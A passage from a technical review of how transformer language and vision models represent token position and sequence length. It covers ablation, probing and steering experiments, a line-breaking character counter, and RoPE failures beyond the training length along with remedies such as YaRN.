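Setting features to zero can harm a model's performance just because the resulting activations are unlike those produced during training. Swapping features between patches avoids much of this problem, because every feature keeps a realistic value. Positional features taken from the same location in another image still indicate the patch's correct position, while those taken from a different patch in the same image indicate the wrong one.

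The table gives the results for the main absolute model. Accuracy is the share of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, that the model classifies correctly. In every feature edit, the researchers added back the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

| Change | Similarity-distance score | Exact-location probe | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 100.0% | 81.2% |
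| Features from the same patch of another image | 0.76 | 99.9% | 80.8% |
| Features from another patch of the same image | 0.14 | 61.3% | 56.0% |
| Positional features set to zero | 0.25 | 67.2% | 61.5% |
| Similar random features set to zero | 0.76 | not measured | 76.6% |
| Whole position table set to zero | 0.01 | 0.6% | 24.9% |
| Whole position table shuffled | 0.01 | 100.0% | 28.5% |

This model lost 24.8 more points with wrong positions than with the harmless swap, and two others lost 24.2 and 31.4 more. The fourth model has no classifier. In one photograph, wrong positions changed the prediction from a coffee pot to a water jug. The researchers chose the features only by where on the grid they respond, without looking at classification, so these losses are strong evidence that the models with absolute encodings use these features.

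The last row shows that a probe can be misleading. When the table of position vectors is shuffled, each location still receives its own fixed vector, so a newly trained probe identifies every location. But the model learned to expect those vectors in different places, and its accuracy falls by 53 points.

### Switching off rotations

The autoencoder worked poorly on the rotary models. In one of them, reconstructing the activations alone raised the similarity-distance score by up to 0.21, and no feature was nearly as specific to a row or column as those in the absolute models. The rotations are easier to edit, because skipping the rotation of a coordinate pair removes exactly its positional signal without changing the rest of the head. The table shows the effect on the main rotary model, measured at the input to the fifth layer.

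| Rotations switched off in every layer | Row probe | Column probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 62.6% |
| Row pairs | 7.8% | 63.4% |
| Column pairs | 71.7% | 7.8% |
| 16 random pairs | 40.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the row rotations dropped the row probe to about chance and left the column probe unaffected, and removing the column rotations did the reverse. The same happened in the other three models, except that removing one set sometimes lowered the other probe's accuracy by a few points. With all rotations removed, both probes were at chance in all four models.

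RoPE applies its rotations in every layer, so later layers can restore positional information that earlier ones lack. The researchers switched off the rotations in the first six layers and left them on in the rest. By the last layer, the models had regained 50–71% of the grid structure, where 0% is the score with no rotations and 100% is the score of the unmodified model. The models with absolute encodings showed no comparable recovery after losing their positional features, because no later layer adds position again.

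Classification accuracy recovered only partly. The main rotary model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.6% to 70.5% with rotations turned off in the first six layers, and to 38.8% with them off in all layers. In a second model, the corresponding figures were 83.9%, 56.3% and 29.5%. Rebuilding position in later layers evidently doesn't make up for its absence from the early layers' computation.

Some heads contribute more to the recovery than others. The researchers ranked heads by how much grid structure was missing when a head's rotations stayed off in the last six layers. In all three rotary models with a classifier, losing the top-ranked head also reduced accuracy the most, by between 4.3 and 7.6 points. However, losing the next most important head reduced accuracy by only about one point less. In an otherwise intact model, losing the top-ranked head reduced accuracy by at most 1.2 points,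 so it matters mainly after the early layers have lost their rotations.

The edge of the image is the main reference point for absolute rows and columns. At the fifth layer, the probes were 95–100% accurate for patches in the outermost row or column but only 14–56% accurate in the middle. A patch at the left edge has no neighbours to its left, which changes what it can attend to. Accuracy at the edge was still 72–91% when attention was blocked to the extra tokens that these models place in front of the patches, so those tokens contribute but are not the main reference point.

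Results from another model, which has both encodings, show the difference between decoding location and using it. Switching off the model's rotations raised the exact-location probe's accuracy from 85.1% to 88.6% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%. The position vectors at the input kept location decodable, but the classifier had come to depend on the rotations.

### What a causal mask changes

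A researcher can edit an absolute embedding once, at the input, but has to switch RoPE off in every layer. This difference should carry over to text because it follows from the encodings themselves. The same controls also apply, especially comparison with a random component that is as active as the one under test.

Removing the encoding doesn't eliminate position information as cleanly in a causal text decoder as it does in these vision models. In the vision models, the encoding is the only source of position, so probes fall to chance without it. A causal decoder that loses its position table or its rotations still has the causal mask, and each attention layer can derive new information about order from it. An image also has four edges as reference points, while a causal text model has only the start of the input, since no token can attend to later ones. None of the four models with absolute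 encodings in the main comparison shares a training recipe with a rotary model, so differences in detail between the two groups may not come from the encodings at all.

Sparse autoencoders find positional features in text models. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, a 2024 research note, examines the vectors entering the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, each of which is the sum of a token embedding and a position vector. About 50 of the autoencoder's 24,576 features respond to position. Most cover a range of neighbouring positions, as the vision features cover bands of rows, but each of the first few positions has at least one feature of its own. Hardly any feature responds to both position and content, which is not very surprising because attention has not yet mixed the two. The features stop working past 128 tokens, the length the autoencoder was trained on.

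Deeper in the same model, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a feature that is active on 6–38% of the first 40 tokens and almost never later. Neither work removes the features and measures the effect, so neither provides a direct counterpart to the vision result.

### Coarsening GPT-2's position table

Another experiment on the smallest GPT-2 tests how much of the position table's detail the model needs. It concerns previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token just before the current one. The obvious way to build one is to look up the neighbouring row of the table, which is easy if the rows lie on a regular curve such as GPT-2's helix.

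Replacing each group of ten consecutive rows of the position embedding matrix with their average gives all ten tokens the same position vector, so these vectors no longer distinguish the order of tokens within a group. Yet the model's output hardly changes. The model still copies a repeated phrase with more than 99% confidence, even when the right answer depends on the exact order of "orange" and "apple". The attention patterns of the three main previous-token heads also look almost the same. Performance starts to degrade only when the groups reach 50 or 100 rows.

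The heads must therefore get the fine detail from somewhere else, probably from the causal mask. Some early heads spread their attention over all the preceding tokens, which leaves a positional signal in the residual stream, as in models with no encoding. A head in the third layer appears to use this signal to attend to the previous token. Its logits rise with the index, so it favours recent tokens, but they drop for any token that matches the current one. Because the mask removes the later tokens and the drop rules out the current token, the previous token has the highest logit.

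Suppose the logits rise by 1 per token and a matching token loses 3. In a long input without repeated words, the weights are:

| Token | Logit | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 − 3 = −3 | 8% |
| Previous | −1 | 58% |
| Two places back | −2 | 21% |
| All earlier tokens | −3 and below | 13% |

A preference for recent tokens, such as ALiBi's, can't pick out the previous token by itself, but it can when combined with a rule about content. This combination should fail when the previous token is the same word as the current one, because the previous token then also loses 3 and the token two places back gets the most attention. GPT-2's heads do have trouble with immediately repeated words.

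A head in the fifth layer is far more precise, putting roughly a hundred times more attention on the previous token than on all others together. It seems to combine the output of the earlier previous-token heads. Averaging the positional part of the residual stream in groups of ten just before the third-layer head ruins that head's attention pattern, but doing the same just before the fifth-layer head barely affects that one's.

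Copying depends partly on this head. Redirecting its attention and doubling its output changed GPT-2's predicted next word from "turtle" (99%) to "pirate" (65%). Redirecting the attention without doubling the output had little effect, probably because other heads supply the same information. A test that removes a single component can therefore miss something that the model uses.

This evidence is mostly attention patterns for a handful of prompts, with no random control. It is good evidence that GPT-2 doesn't need precise rows to find the previous token, but it doesn't show that the table is useless, since averages of ten rows still indicate roughly where a token is.

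### Removing directions and heads from text models

Wang ran a larger test with random controls. Wang gave the models a sequence of 128 random tokens followed by a copy of it, and measured how much better they predicted the second copy than the first. Wang then deleted two directions from the residual stream in every layer. In GPT-2, these were the two main directions of the position table, and in the rotary Pythia models, they were the two main directions of the average activations at each index.

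| Model | Copying lost, positional directions | Copying lost, random directions | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 31% | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2% | 1.3% | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 2% | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| Pythia 160M | 32% | 3.0% | 4.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 88% | 0.2% | 6.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 68% | 0.2% | 9.3 |

The first two columns alone are weak evidence that the rotary models depend far more on these directions, because the deletion left the Pythia models barely able to predict ordinary text. A rise of 4.2 in the loss multiplies perplexity by about 67, and models this damaged would fail at copying no matter what the directions carried. The unusually large activation at index 0 may have dominated the averages, in which case the deletion removed much more than position. Random directions match the deleted ones in number but not in strength, the same weakness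 as the first random set in the vision study. The result for GPT-2 small is easier to interpret because the model lost almost a third of its copying ability with little general damage.

In rotary models, the evidence is better for heads that use relative position. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) describes removing one component of each attention head, one head at a time, in three such models and measuring the loss on repeated text. In each model, the removal that raised the loss most was in one of the two heads that attend most strongly to the previous token. Loss rose from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia 410M, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia 1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama 3 8B. Absolute position has been harder to locate. When Ruscio and colleagues targeted it in Llama-3.2-1B, their removals had less effect than removing random heads.

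### How the encoding changes retrieval

Position can also help a model look up a fact in its input. Suppose a model reads "the cup is in Box B, the hat is in Box C, the pen is in Box A, the key is in Box D" and is asked where the key is. It could look for the word "key" or for the fourth item. *Shifting Mechanisms* uses activation patching to tell these strategies apart. It first runs the model on a second prompt, in which the hat comes first, in Box A, and the question is about the hat. It then copies the activations at the end of that prompt into the run on the original list, just before the model retrieves its answer.

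| Copied information that the model uses | Answer |
|---|---|
| Place in the list (first) | B |
| Object in the question (hat) | C |
| A pointer to the answer itself | A |
| None | D |

The study covers 22 models from eight families, with lists of 20 items and 29 versions of the task. Thirteen models use standard RoPE in every layer. The other nine, the mixed models, vary the encoding between layers, for example by leaving some layers without one. Place in the list was the most common of the three kinds of information in every standard RoPE model and in none of the mixed ones. The difference can be small, though. The ratio of answers based on place to answers based on the other two kinds was 0.59 in the lowest RoPE model and 0.53 in the highest mixed one, and the groups overlap on some individual tasks.

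Three models with 665 million parameters and the same training settings give a better comparison. In the second and third, half the layers let each token attend only to a window of 128 tokens. The third also has no positional encoding in its full-attention layers. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict each item's place in the list, from 1 to 20, and tested two kinds of retrieval from long inputs.

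| | RoPE, full attention | RoPE, half windowed | RoPE in windowed layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers based on place in the list | 17.6% | 19.4% | 10.0% |
| Answers based on the object | 56.6% | 46.6% | 68.6% |
| Probe accuracy for place in the list | 94.8% | 91.6% | 82.7% |
| Finding one of four similar keys | 84.6% | 75.4% | 57.4% |
| Answering several queries at once | 35.0% | 38.4% | 85.7% |

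Removing RoPE from the full-attention layers roughly halved the model's use of place in the list and made place harder to decode, while a probe for the object stayed about 99% accurate. The proposed explanation is that the layers that still have RoPE can attend to only 128 tokens, which makes it harder to learn a consistent numbering of the whole list. This is plausible but wasn't tested by varying the window size.

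Probe accuracy is a poor guide to how much these models use position. In the first model, the probe identified an item's place 94.8% of the time, but place determined the answer in only 17.6% of the patching tests. The second model's probe was less accurate, but that model's answers depended on place slightly more often.

The third model, which relied more on content, did much better when it had to return several values but worse when it had to choose between similar keys. In the test shown here, all four keys shared two of their four words, and the gap between the first and third models was 27.2 points. When the keys had no words in common, the gap was only 8.8 points. The move from place to content can't explain every difference, because the second model also got worse at choosing between keys, even though it didn't rely more on content. After further training on longer inputs, about half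 of the second model's wrong answers contained none of the listed values and were mostly repeated text, while most of the third model's errors gave the value of another key.

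## Reading sequence length and remaining length

The index of the latest token also gives the length of the text so far, since a token at index 99 is the hundredth. But "length" can refer to three other quantities, and a causal model can't compute all of them.

| Quantity | Example | What a causal model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Length so far | tokens up to and including this one | compute it at every token |
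| Full length of a given input | tokens in a whole prompt | compute it at the last token, only predict it before then |
| Length of an unwritten answer | tokens left before the model stops | predict it, or compute it if the task fixes it |
| Length in other units | characters since the last line break | compute it from the lengths of the tokens |

The causal mask explains the second row. If two prompts share their first 11 tokens, their activations at index 10 are identical, even if one prompt has 20 tokens and the other has 2,000. A probe at index 10 can only predict the full length from clues in the text so far, such as whether it reads like a question or a contract, since questions tend to be shorter. In an encoder, information about the full length can reach every token.

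The length of an answer the model hasn't written yet is even harder to read from activations. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to answers of different lengths, and the activations at the end of the prompt can't determine which length will occur.

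### Learning when to stop

A model stops writing by producing an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, so learning to predict this token encourages a network to track length. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) compared networks trained with and without EOS tokens. Most were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

In one task, the LSTMs had to close nested brackets, and all of them did so perfectly at training lengths. On sequences about ten times longer, the networks trained with EOS scored between 0.60 and 0.68, depending on the depth of nesting, while those trained without it scored between 0.86 and 0.98. The hidden states formed clusters according to which brackets were open. With EOS training, each cluster was elongated, and the states moved from one end to the other as the sequence went on. Newman and colleagues called these clusters "length manifolds".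 Beyond the training length, the states gathered at the tips of the clusters or left them.

A second task was to turn instructions such as "walk left twice" into a list of actions. The test supplied the correct output length, so the networks didn't have to decide when to stop. LSTMs trained on outputs of up to 22 tokens got 18% of longer outputs right with EOS training and 61% without it. The difference was much smaller for transformers (53% and 58%). In translation, removing EOS had no consistent effect. Newman and colleagues showed that learning when to stop can change how a network represents length, but their evidence about hidden states comes from LSTMs on artificial tasks.

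### Predicting how much is left

In July 2026, *How Much is Left?* tested whether linear probes could predict the remaining length of a transformer's answer. If the answer has T tokens, including EOS, T − t tokens remain after the first t. The study used two probes, each of which took the activations from all layers together:

1. The Completion Length Probe predicts T once, from the last token of the prompt.
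2. The Remaining Count Probe predicts T − t at every token of the answer, from that token's activations.

The first of two baselines always predicts the median remaining length in the test data. The second, a countdown, starts from the Completion Length Probe's estimate and subtracts one per token, so an estimate of 200 becomes 150 after 50 tokens. Since the countdown uses no activations from the answer, a probe that beats it may be using information that appeared during writing.

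The main models were instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. In two of the seven datasets, the model has to count up to or down from a given number. The other five contain school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), problems that need long reasoning (OpenThoughts-1k) and factual questions (TriviaQA). The table gives the MAE for Llama, in tokens.

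| Dataset | Median | Countdown | Remaining Count Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Counting down | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

On GSM8K, the countdown alone achieves 78% of the probe's improvement over the median. Most of what the probe can predict is therefore available from the prompt and the number of tokens written so far. The Remaining Count Probe beat the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. It beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of them, came within a token of it in two, and did worse in five.

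Even where the Remaining Count Probe is more accurate than the countdown, the gap may not come entirely from new information. Each GSM8K answer provides one training example per token, typically around 200, for the Remaining Count Probe, but only one for the Completion Length Probe. The countdown may be less accurate partly because its starting estimate comes from a probe trained on far fewer examples.

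The study also has no baseline that predicts remaining length from the token index alone, for example by counting down from the median answer length. Without the index, even a predictor given the exact total length of a 200-token answer would be off by 50 tokens on average, so part of the Remaining Count Probe's success could come from decoding the index.

The study excluded answers that reached a limit of 1,024 tokens. This removed fewer than 1% of Llama's GSM8K answers but 31% of its test answers on OpenThoughts-1k, so the results for that dataset cover only shorter answers.

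### What the prompt gives away

Some prompts contain obvious clues to the length of the answer. To measure their effect, the researchers predicted the length of Llama's GSM8K answers from surface features of the question, namely its length and the words it contained. They used ridge regression, a linear regression that discourages large weights.

| Prediction of the whole answer's length | MAE (tokens) |
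|---|---|
| Median answer length | 58.7 |
| Question length | 52.4 |
| Words in the question | 52.0 |
| Question length and words | 50.5 |
| Completion Length Probe | 42.3 |
| Median of nine other answers to the same question | 34.8 |

The surface features account for half of the probe's improvement over the median. The rest must come from something this regression can't extract, such as the number of steps a problem needs.

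For the last row, the researchers generated ten answers to each question and predicted the length of each from the other nine. This method's error of 34.8 tokens comes mainly from random sampling during generation, which no probe on the prompt could predict. The Completion Length Probe's error is only 7.5 tokens higher, so it is fairly close to the limit for this model and dataset.

### The jump at "Wait"

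A probe's estimate of remaining length can rise when an answer changes course, unlike a simple countdown. Models often write "Wait" when they start to correct a mistake. Llama never did so in its GSM8K test answers, so the experiment used Qwen3-4B, which wrote it 55 times in 1,287 answers. The Remaining Count Probe's estimate rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at these points, but fell by 0.7 at control tokens from similar positions in other answers.

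This looks like evidence that the model represents that more work remains. But the paper warns that the control tokens were different words. In the training answers, "Wait" usually comes before a long stretch of text, so the probe could have learned to add about 70 tokens to its prediction whenever that word appears. The probe's input includes the token embeddings, which make the word easy to identify. A better test would compare cases where "Wait" precedes a long continuation with cases where it precedes a short one.

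The estimates around the jump can also be far from the true remaining length. In one example, the estimate rose from 71 to 277 tokens when 802 tokens remained.

### Transfer and steering

A probe might learn the typical answer lengths of its training dataset rather than a general signal of remaining length. *How Much is Left?* therefore tested each probe on the other datasets and compared its predictions with the median baseline for the new data. Probes trained on natural-language datasets beat that baseline in 29 of 44 tests. Probes trained on the counting tasks beat it in only two of 28, both when transferring from counting up to counting down.

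One likely reason is that a number in the prompt determines the length of a counting answer. The probe can rely on any direction that represents that number, but such a direction is little help in predicting the length of a mathematical explanation.

Transfer from natural language was also limited. Llama's OpenThoughts-1k probe had a mean absolute error of 100 tokens on counting up, which was better than the median baseline (118) but far worse than a probe trained on that task (35). This measure may understate transfer, because it penalises a probe that tracks progress correctly but predicts longer or shorter answers overall.

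To test steering, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's weight vector for a single layer to the residual stream at every token. At layer 24 of Llama, steering in the negative direction shortened GSM8K answers from an average of 227 tokens to 155, and steering equally strongly in the positive direction lengthened them to 283. Steering at the other two layers had erratic effects. Slight positive steering shortened the answers at layer 8 but made 67% of them reach the 1,024-token limit at layer 16.

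The researchers chose layer 24 and the range of strengths after seeing the results, and they didn't compare the probe's direction with random ones. The experiment shows that changing activations along the probe's direction can alter length, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to determine when to stop.

### Reasoning length and progress

Reasoning models write a long series of intermediate steps before their final answer. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, predicted the number of reasoning tokens before the model had written any. On MATH, the correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 for models ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

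They then averaged the activations for each of the dataset's five difficulty levels and subtracted the average for the easiest level from the other four. The resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction and grew longer with difficulty. Subtracting a multiple of the average of these vectors from the activations shortened the reasoning but left the length of the final answer unchanged. Because Sheng and colleagues derived this direction from difficulty, it may represent how hard a question is rather than a planned number of tokens.

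*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, 2025) trained linear probes to predict what fraction of a reasoning trace had already been written. It divided each trace into ten equal parts, and the probes had to identify which part a token came from. The best probe was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but its accuracy fell to 21.2% on traces longer than any in its training data. The paper cautions that a probe could beat chance using only the token index and the typical length of a trace, with no information about how close the model is to a solution.

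Even rough predictions of answer length can help companies that run language models, because long answers can hold up short ones on a busy server. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OUTLETS*, distinguish static prediction, made before the first token of the answer, from dynamic prediction, which the system updates as the model writes. Their predictor uses the internal states of a small draft network that proposes upcoming tokens for the main model to check. In their tests, scheduling requests by its predictions reduced the 99th-percentile waiting time for short requests by 34.8%.

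### Counting characters to break a line

In some tasks, a model can compute the remaining length from the text. For example, to decide whether to start a new line in text with a fixed line width, a model needs the number of characters in the current line, the maximum width and the length of the next word. The input contains none of these numbers, only tokens of varying length.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model reliably predicted where lines would break.

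After the second layer, a linear probe could predict the number of characters in the current line with an R² of 0.985. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance between the average activations for each count from 1 to 150. Within those six dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, even though a linear probe can predict the count well. The curve looks like a helix in the first three dimensions. It is a one-dimensional manifold because a single number, the count, specifies each point on it.

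The shape resembles GPT-2's position table, and Gurnee and colleagues offer an explanation that may apply to both. A model needs similar vectors for neighbouring counts and different vectors for distant ones, but it has only a few dimensions for them. In a simulation, they placed 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracted to its nearest neighbours and repelled by the rest, and the points settled into a rippled curve.

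The model uses attention to compare the current character count with the line width. Each newline token carries information about the width of the line it ends. In certain heads, called boundary heads, the query represents the count and the key represents the previous line's width. The matrices Wq and Wk rotate the count and width curves so that they line up when the count is slightly below the width. The head then attends strongly to the newline, which signals that the line is almost full.

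Suppose both curves were circles on which each character corresponds to two degrees. Rotating the query by another ten degrees would make the match strongest five characters before the limit. This is similar to how a RoPE head attends to the previous token, except that here the learned matrices supply the rotation. One boundary head can't measure the remaining space alone, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Several heads with different offsets can together distinguish these cases.

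### Changing the count

The interventions show that the model uses this count. In one prompt, the line width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including a space and a full stop. The model correctly predicts a line break. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that represents 42 with the average for other counts, the prediction changed accordingly. Editing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to produce this change.

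They also deleted the main count directions from an early layer. The model's loss rose substantially only when the next token was a line break. This specificity makes the result more convincing than Wang's deletion of positional directions in Pythia, which made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The count starts to form in the first layer. Several heads attend to the previous newline early in a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens as the line gets longer. Attention on the newline thus indicates roughly how many tokens have passed, much as attention to BOS does in Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction for NoPE models. The heads convert this token count into characters at about four per token and adjust for unusually long or short tokens.

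The researchers used their understanding of this mechanism to disrupt it. In records of code changes, "@@" marks a place where counting may need to restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tested had a smaller effect.

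*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe for the character count was most accurate at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86. Removing three principal components at that layer sharply increased line-breaking errors, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

They then trained the model to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. But copying just the improved helix back into the original model only reduced the error to 12.9, so most of the improvement came from other changes during training.

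### Counting down to other goals

The same kind of comparison occurs outside line breaking. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences with a given number of words and a given final word. They then copied activations from a prompt with a shorter target length into one with a longer target. Copying them at the token "-word" (as in "10-word"), in layers up to 18, made the model much more likely to produce the final word at the shorter length.

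Three heads in layer 18 appear to use this information. Their combined output grows as the sentence approaches its target length. Dunefsky and colleagues identified the heads by the size of their outputs, not by removing them, so the evidence for their role is weaker than the evidence for where the target length is stored.

The model can also infer a target length that the prompt doesn't state. Given two random strings of equal length, it predicts that a third will have the same length. Replacing the activations at the ends of the first two strings with those from shorter strings made the model predict an earlier end for the third. In the layer 18 heads, the keys represent the target length and the queries represent the current position. For two of the heads, the keys and queries match most strongly when the current position is about equal to the target length, as in Claude's line breaking.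 Probes built from the heads' outputs also responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, which suggests that the model uses these heads in many tasks.

### Prompt length as a confound

The index of the last token gives the length of the prompt, so a probe at that token can use length to predict another property. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested for this in a probe that uses activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether Qwen3-4B will solve a programming task.

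The study measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 444 tasks, the probe reached 0.881, but prompt length alone reached 0.657. Di Cicco then removed the linear effect of length from the activations, a procedure called residualising:

1. For each of the 2,560 entries in the activation vector, fit a straight line that predicts the entry from prompt length, using only the training tasks.
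2. Subtract the predicted value from the actual value, in both the training and test tasks.
3. Train a new probe on the differences.

If the fitted line for one entry is 2 + 0.01 × length, it predicts 5 for a prompt of 300 tokens. If the actual value is 5.4, the new probe receives the difference, 0.4.

After residualising, the probe's AUC fell by only 0.039, to 0.842. Subtracting linear fits doesn't remove curved relationships, such as an entry that rises and then falls as the prompt gets longer. But three nonlinear models that used only prompt length also had AUCs no higher than 0.657, so length can't explain most of the probe's success.

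Other properties of the prompt could still explain the probe's accuracy. The tasks vary in difficulty, so a probe that detected only difficulty would also predict which ones the model solves. Residualising can also remove too much. If harder tasks tend to have longer descriptions, subtracting the effect of length also removes some information about difficulty.

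## Checking position beyond the training length

Most of the results so far come from inputs no longer than the training window, the length of the longest sequence in a model's training data. A model that handles position perfectly within that window can fail completely on longer inputs, and the cause depends on the encoding.

| Encoding | What is new on a longer input |
|---|---|
| Learned table | indices whose rows training never adjusted |
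| RoPE | offsets at which the slow pairs reach new angles |
| NoPE | counts beyond those the later layers learned to interpret |

A NoPE decoder that infers position from its attention to BOS learns to convert that signal into an index only up to the training length. Beyond that length, its estimate can drift from the true position.

### Untrained rows

A programmer could add rows to GPT-2's position table so that it accepts longer inputs, but the new rows would contain nothing useful. Singh, Mishra and Raut studied this failure in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (July 2026), using a model with one attention layer, one head and no feed-forward network. The input was a string of random tokens from a vocabulary of 20, and the model had to output the token K places before the last one. They trained it on strings of 8 to 16 tokens and tested it on strings of up to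 48.

With K = 1, both a RoPE model and one with a learned table scored 100% at the training lengths. At length 48, the RoPE model scored 83%, while the learned-table model fell to about 7%, close to the 5% expected from guessing.

No training input has a token at index 16 or above, so the loss doesn't depend on those rows of the learned table and their gradient is always zero. They keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if training includes weight decay. At length 48, the last token is at index 47 and the target at index 46, so nothing the model has learned about position directs attention to the target. The trained head instead attends most to some fixed index inside the training range. Stretching the table, rescaling the indices or reusing the last trained row all left accuracy near chance.

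A RoPE logit depends on position only through the offset between query and key, so a head that attends most to the token K places back at length 16 also does so at length 48, unless one of the new, longer offsets gets a higher logit. In these experiments, attention peaked at the right offset in every run and at every length. For K = 2 and above, the queries and keys had the same geometry as in Gemma's previous-token head, with a rotation of K places instead of one.

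Accuracy still declines because more tokens compete for attention. If r is the average of the other tokens' exponentiated logits, each divided by the target's, the target's attention weight at length L is

1 / (1 + (L − 1) r)

For K = 3, the fitted r was 0.0096, which gives the target 87% of the attention at length 16 and 69% at length 48. If the same formula held at 8,192 tokens, the target would get 1.3%.

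Singh and colleagues present this as a result about implicit bias, the tendency of training to produce one solution among the many that fit the data. Both encodings can express a rule that works at every length, but the model learns that rule only with the relative encoding. The result was similar for a larger model, with two layers and four heads, that had to shift a whole sequence by three places. At length 48, the model scored 100% with RoPE and 37% with the learned table, roughly the share of tokens at indices used in training (16 of 48).

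A relative scheme isn't enough by itself, however. ALiBi scored about 97% at length 48 for K = 1 but at most 13% for K = 2, because its fixed bias toward recent tokens made it select the previous token instead. The proof applies only to untrained rows, so it doesn't cover absolute schemes such as sinusoids or a table whose rows are all trained.

### One rotary pair at 8K and 32K

According to Singh and colleagues, a RoPE model should get worse gradually on longer inputs as its attention spreads out. In November 2026, Hu and colleagues reported a sudden failure instead. They trained models with 345 million parameters on 8,192-token inputs and tested them on three retrieval tasks from the RULER benchmark: finding a single fact, finding a fact among similar ones (multi-key), and following a chain of variable assignments. A model with RoPE and full attention found the single fact 100% of the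 time at 8K tokens and never at 16K.

These models have 64 coordinates per head, or 32 pairs, and a frequency base of 10,000. So pair 28, counting from 0, rotates by 0.000316 radians per token.

| Input length | Largest offset | Angle at that offset |
|---|---|---|
| 8K | 8,191 | 2.59 radians (148°) |
| 16K | 16,383 | 5.18 radians (297°) |
| 32K | 32,767 | 10.36 radians (594°, or 1.65 turns) |

In training, this pair covers only the angles from 0° to 148°. If a query and key start out aligned, the pair's contribution to their score falls steadily over that range, from its maximum to −85% of that maximum, so the model can use it as a measure of distance. At 32K, the pair covers the whole circle. Its contribution reaches its lowest point at an offset of about 9,900 and returns to its maximum at about 19,900, so it is the same for a token that far away as for one right next to the query. This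 is one of seven pairs, out of 32, that do not complete a full turn within 8K.

Position Interpolation, an early remedy, divides every index by s, the ratio of the new length to the training length. At 32K, s is 4, so pair 28 rotates no more than 148°, as in training. But the fast pairs also rotate only a quarter as far per token, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart.

YaRN adjusts each pair according to its speed. In the version that Hu and colleagues used, pairs that make more than 32 turns in the training window keep their speed, those that make less than one turn slow down by the full factor s, and the rest slow down by an intermediate amount. YaRN also sharpens attention slightly. The table shows its effect on the full-attention model without retraining.

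| Task | 8K | 16K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact, RoPE | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Single fact, with YaRN | 100% | 99% | 92% | 44% |
| Multi-key, RoPE | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-key, with YaRN | 99% | 93% | 84% | 39% |
| Variable tracking, RoPE | 42% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Variable tracking, with YaRN | 42% | 21% | 6% | 1% |

The weights are the same with and without YaRN, so this is good evidence that the rotations caused much of the collapse. The sharpening probably can't explain the recovery. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, tried sharpening alone on a RoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters, and attention still began to scatter at almost the same length.

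Gradual dilution doesn't explain the collapse either. In the formula above, if r stays the same, doubling the input length at most halves the target's weight, which shouldn't take accuracy from 100% to zero. But new angles aren't always harmful. In the small fixed-offset model, 28 of the 32 pairs hadn't completed a full turn by length 16, yet the model still did well at length 48. The damage presumably depends on how much the model relies on the pairs that reach unfamiliar angles.

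### Leaving the slow pairs unrotated

A model can also avoid the unfamiliar angles from the start. In *HoPE*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2024) trained 125-million-parameter models on 512-token inputs and measured how much each rotary pair contributed to attention. The pairs that made between half a turn and a full turn in the training window contributed most to the average attention pattern. On 1,024-token inputs, these pairs pushed the first layer's logits outside their usual range, and the attention patterns in later layers then broke down.

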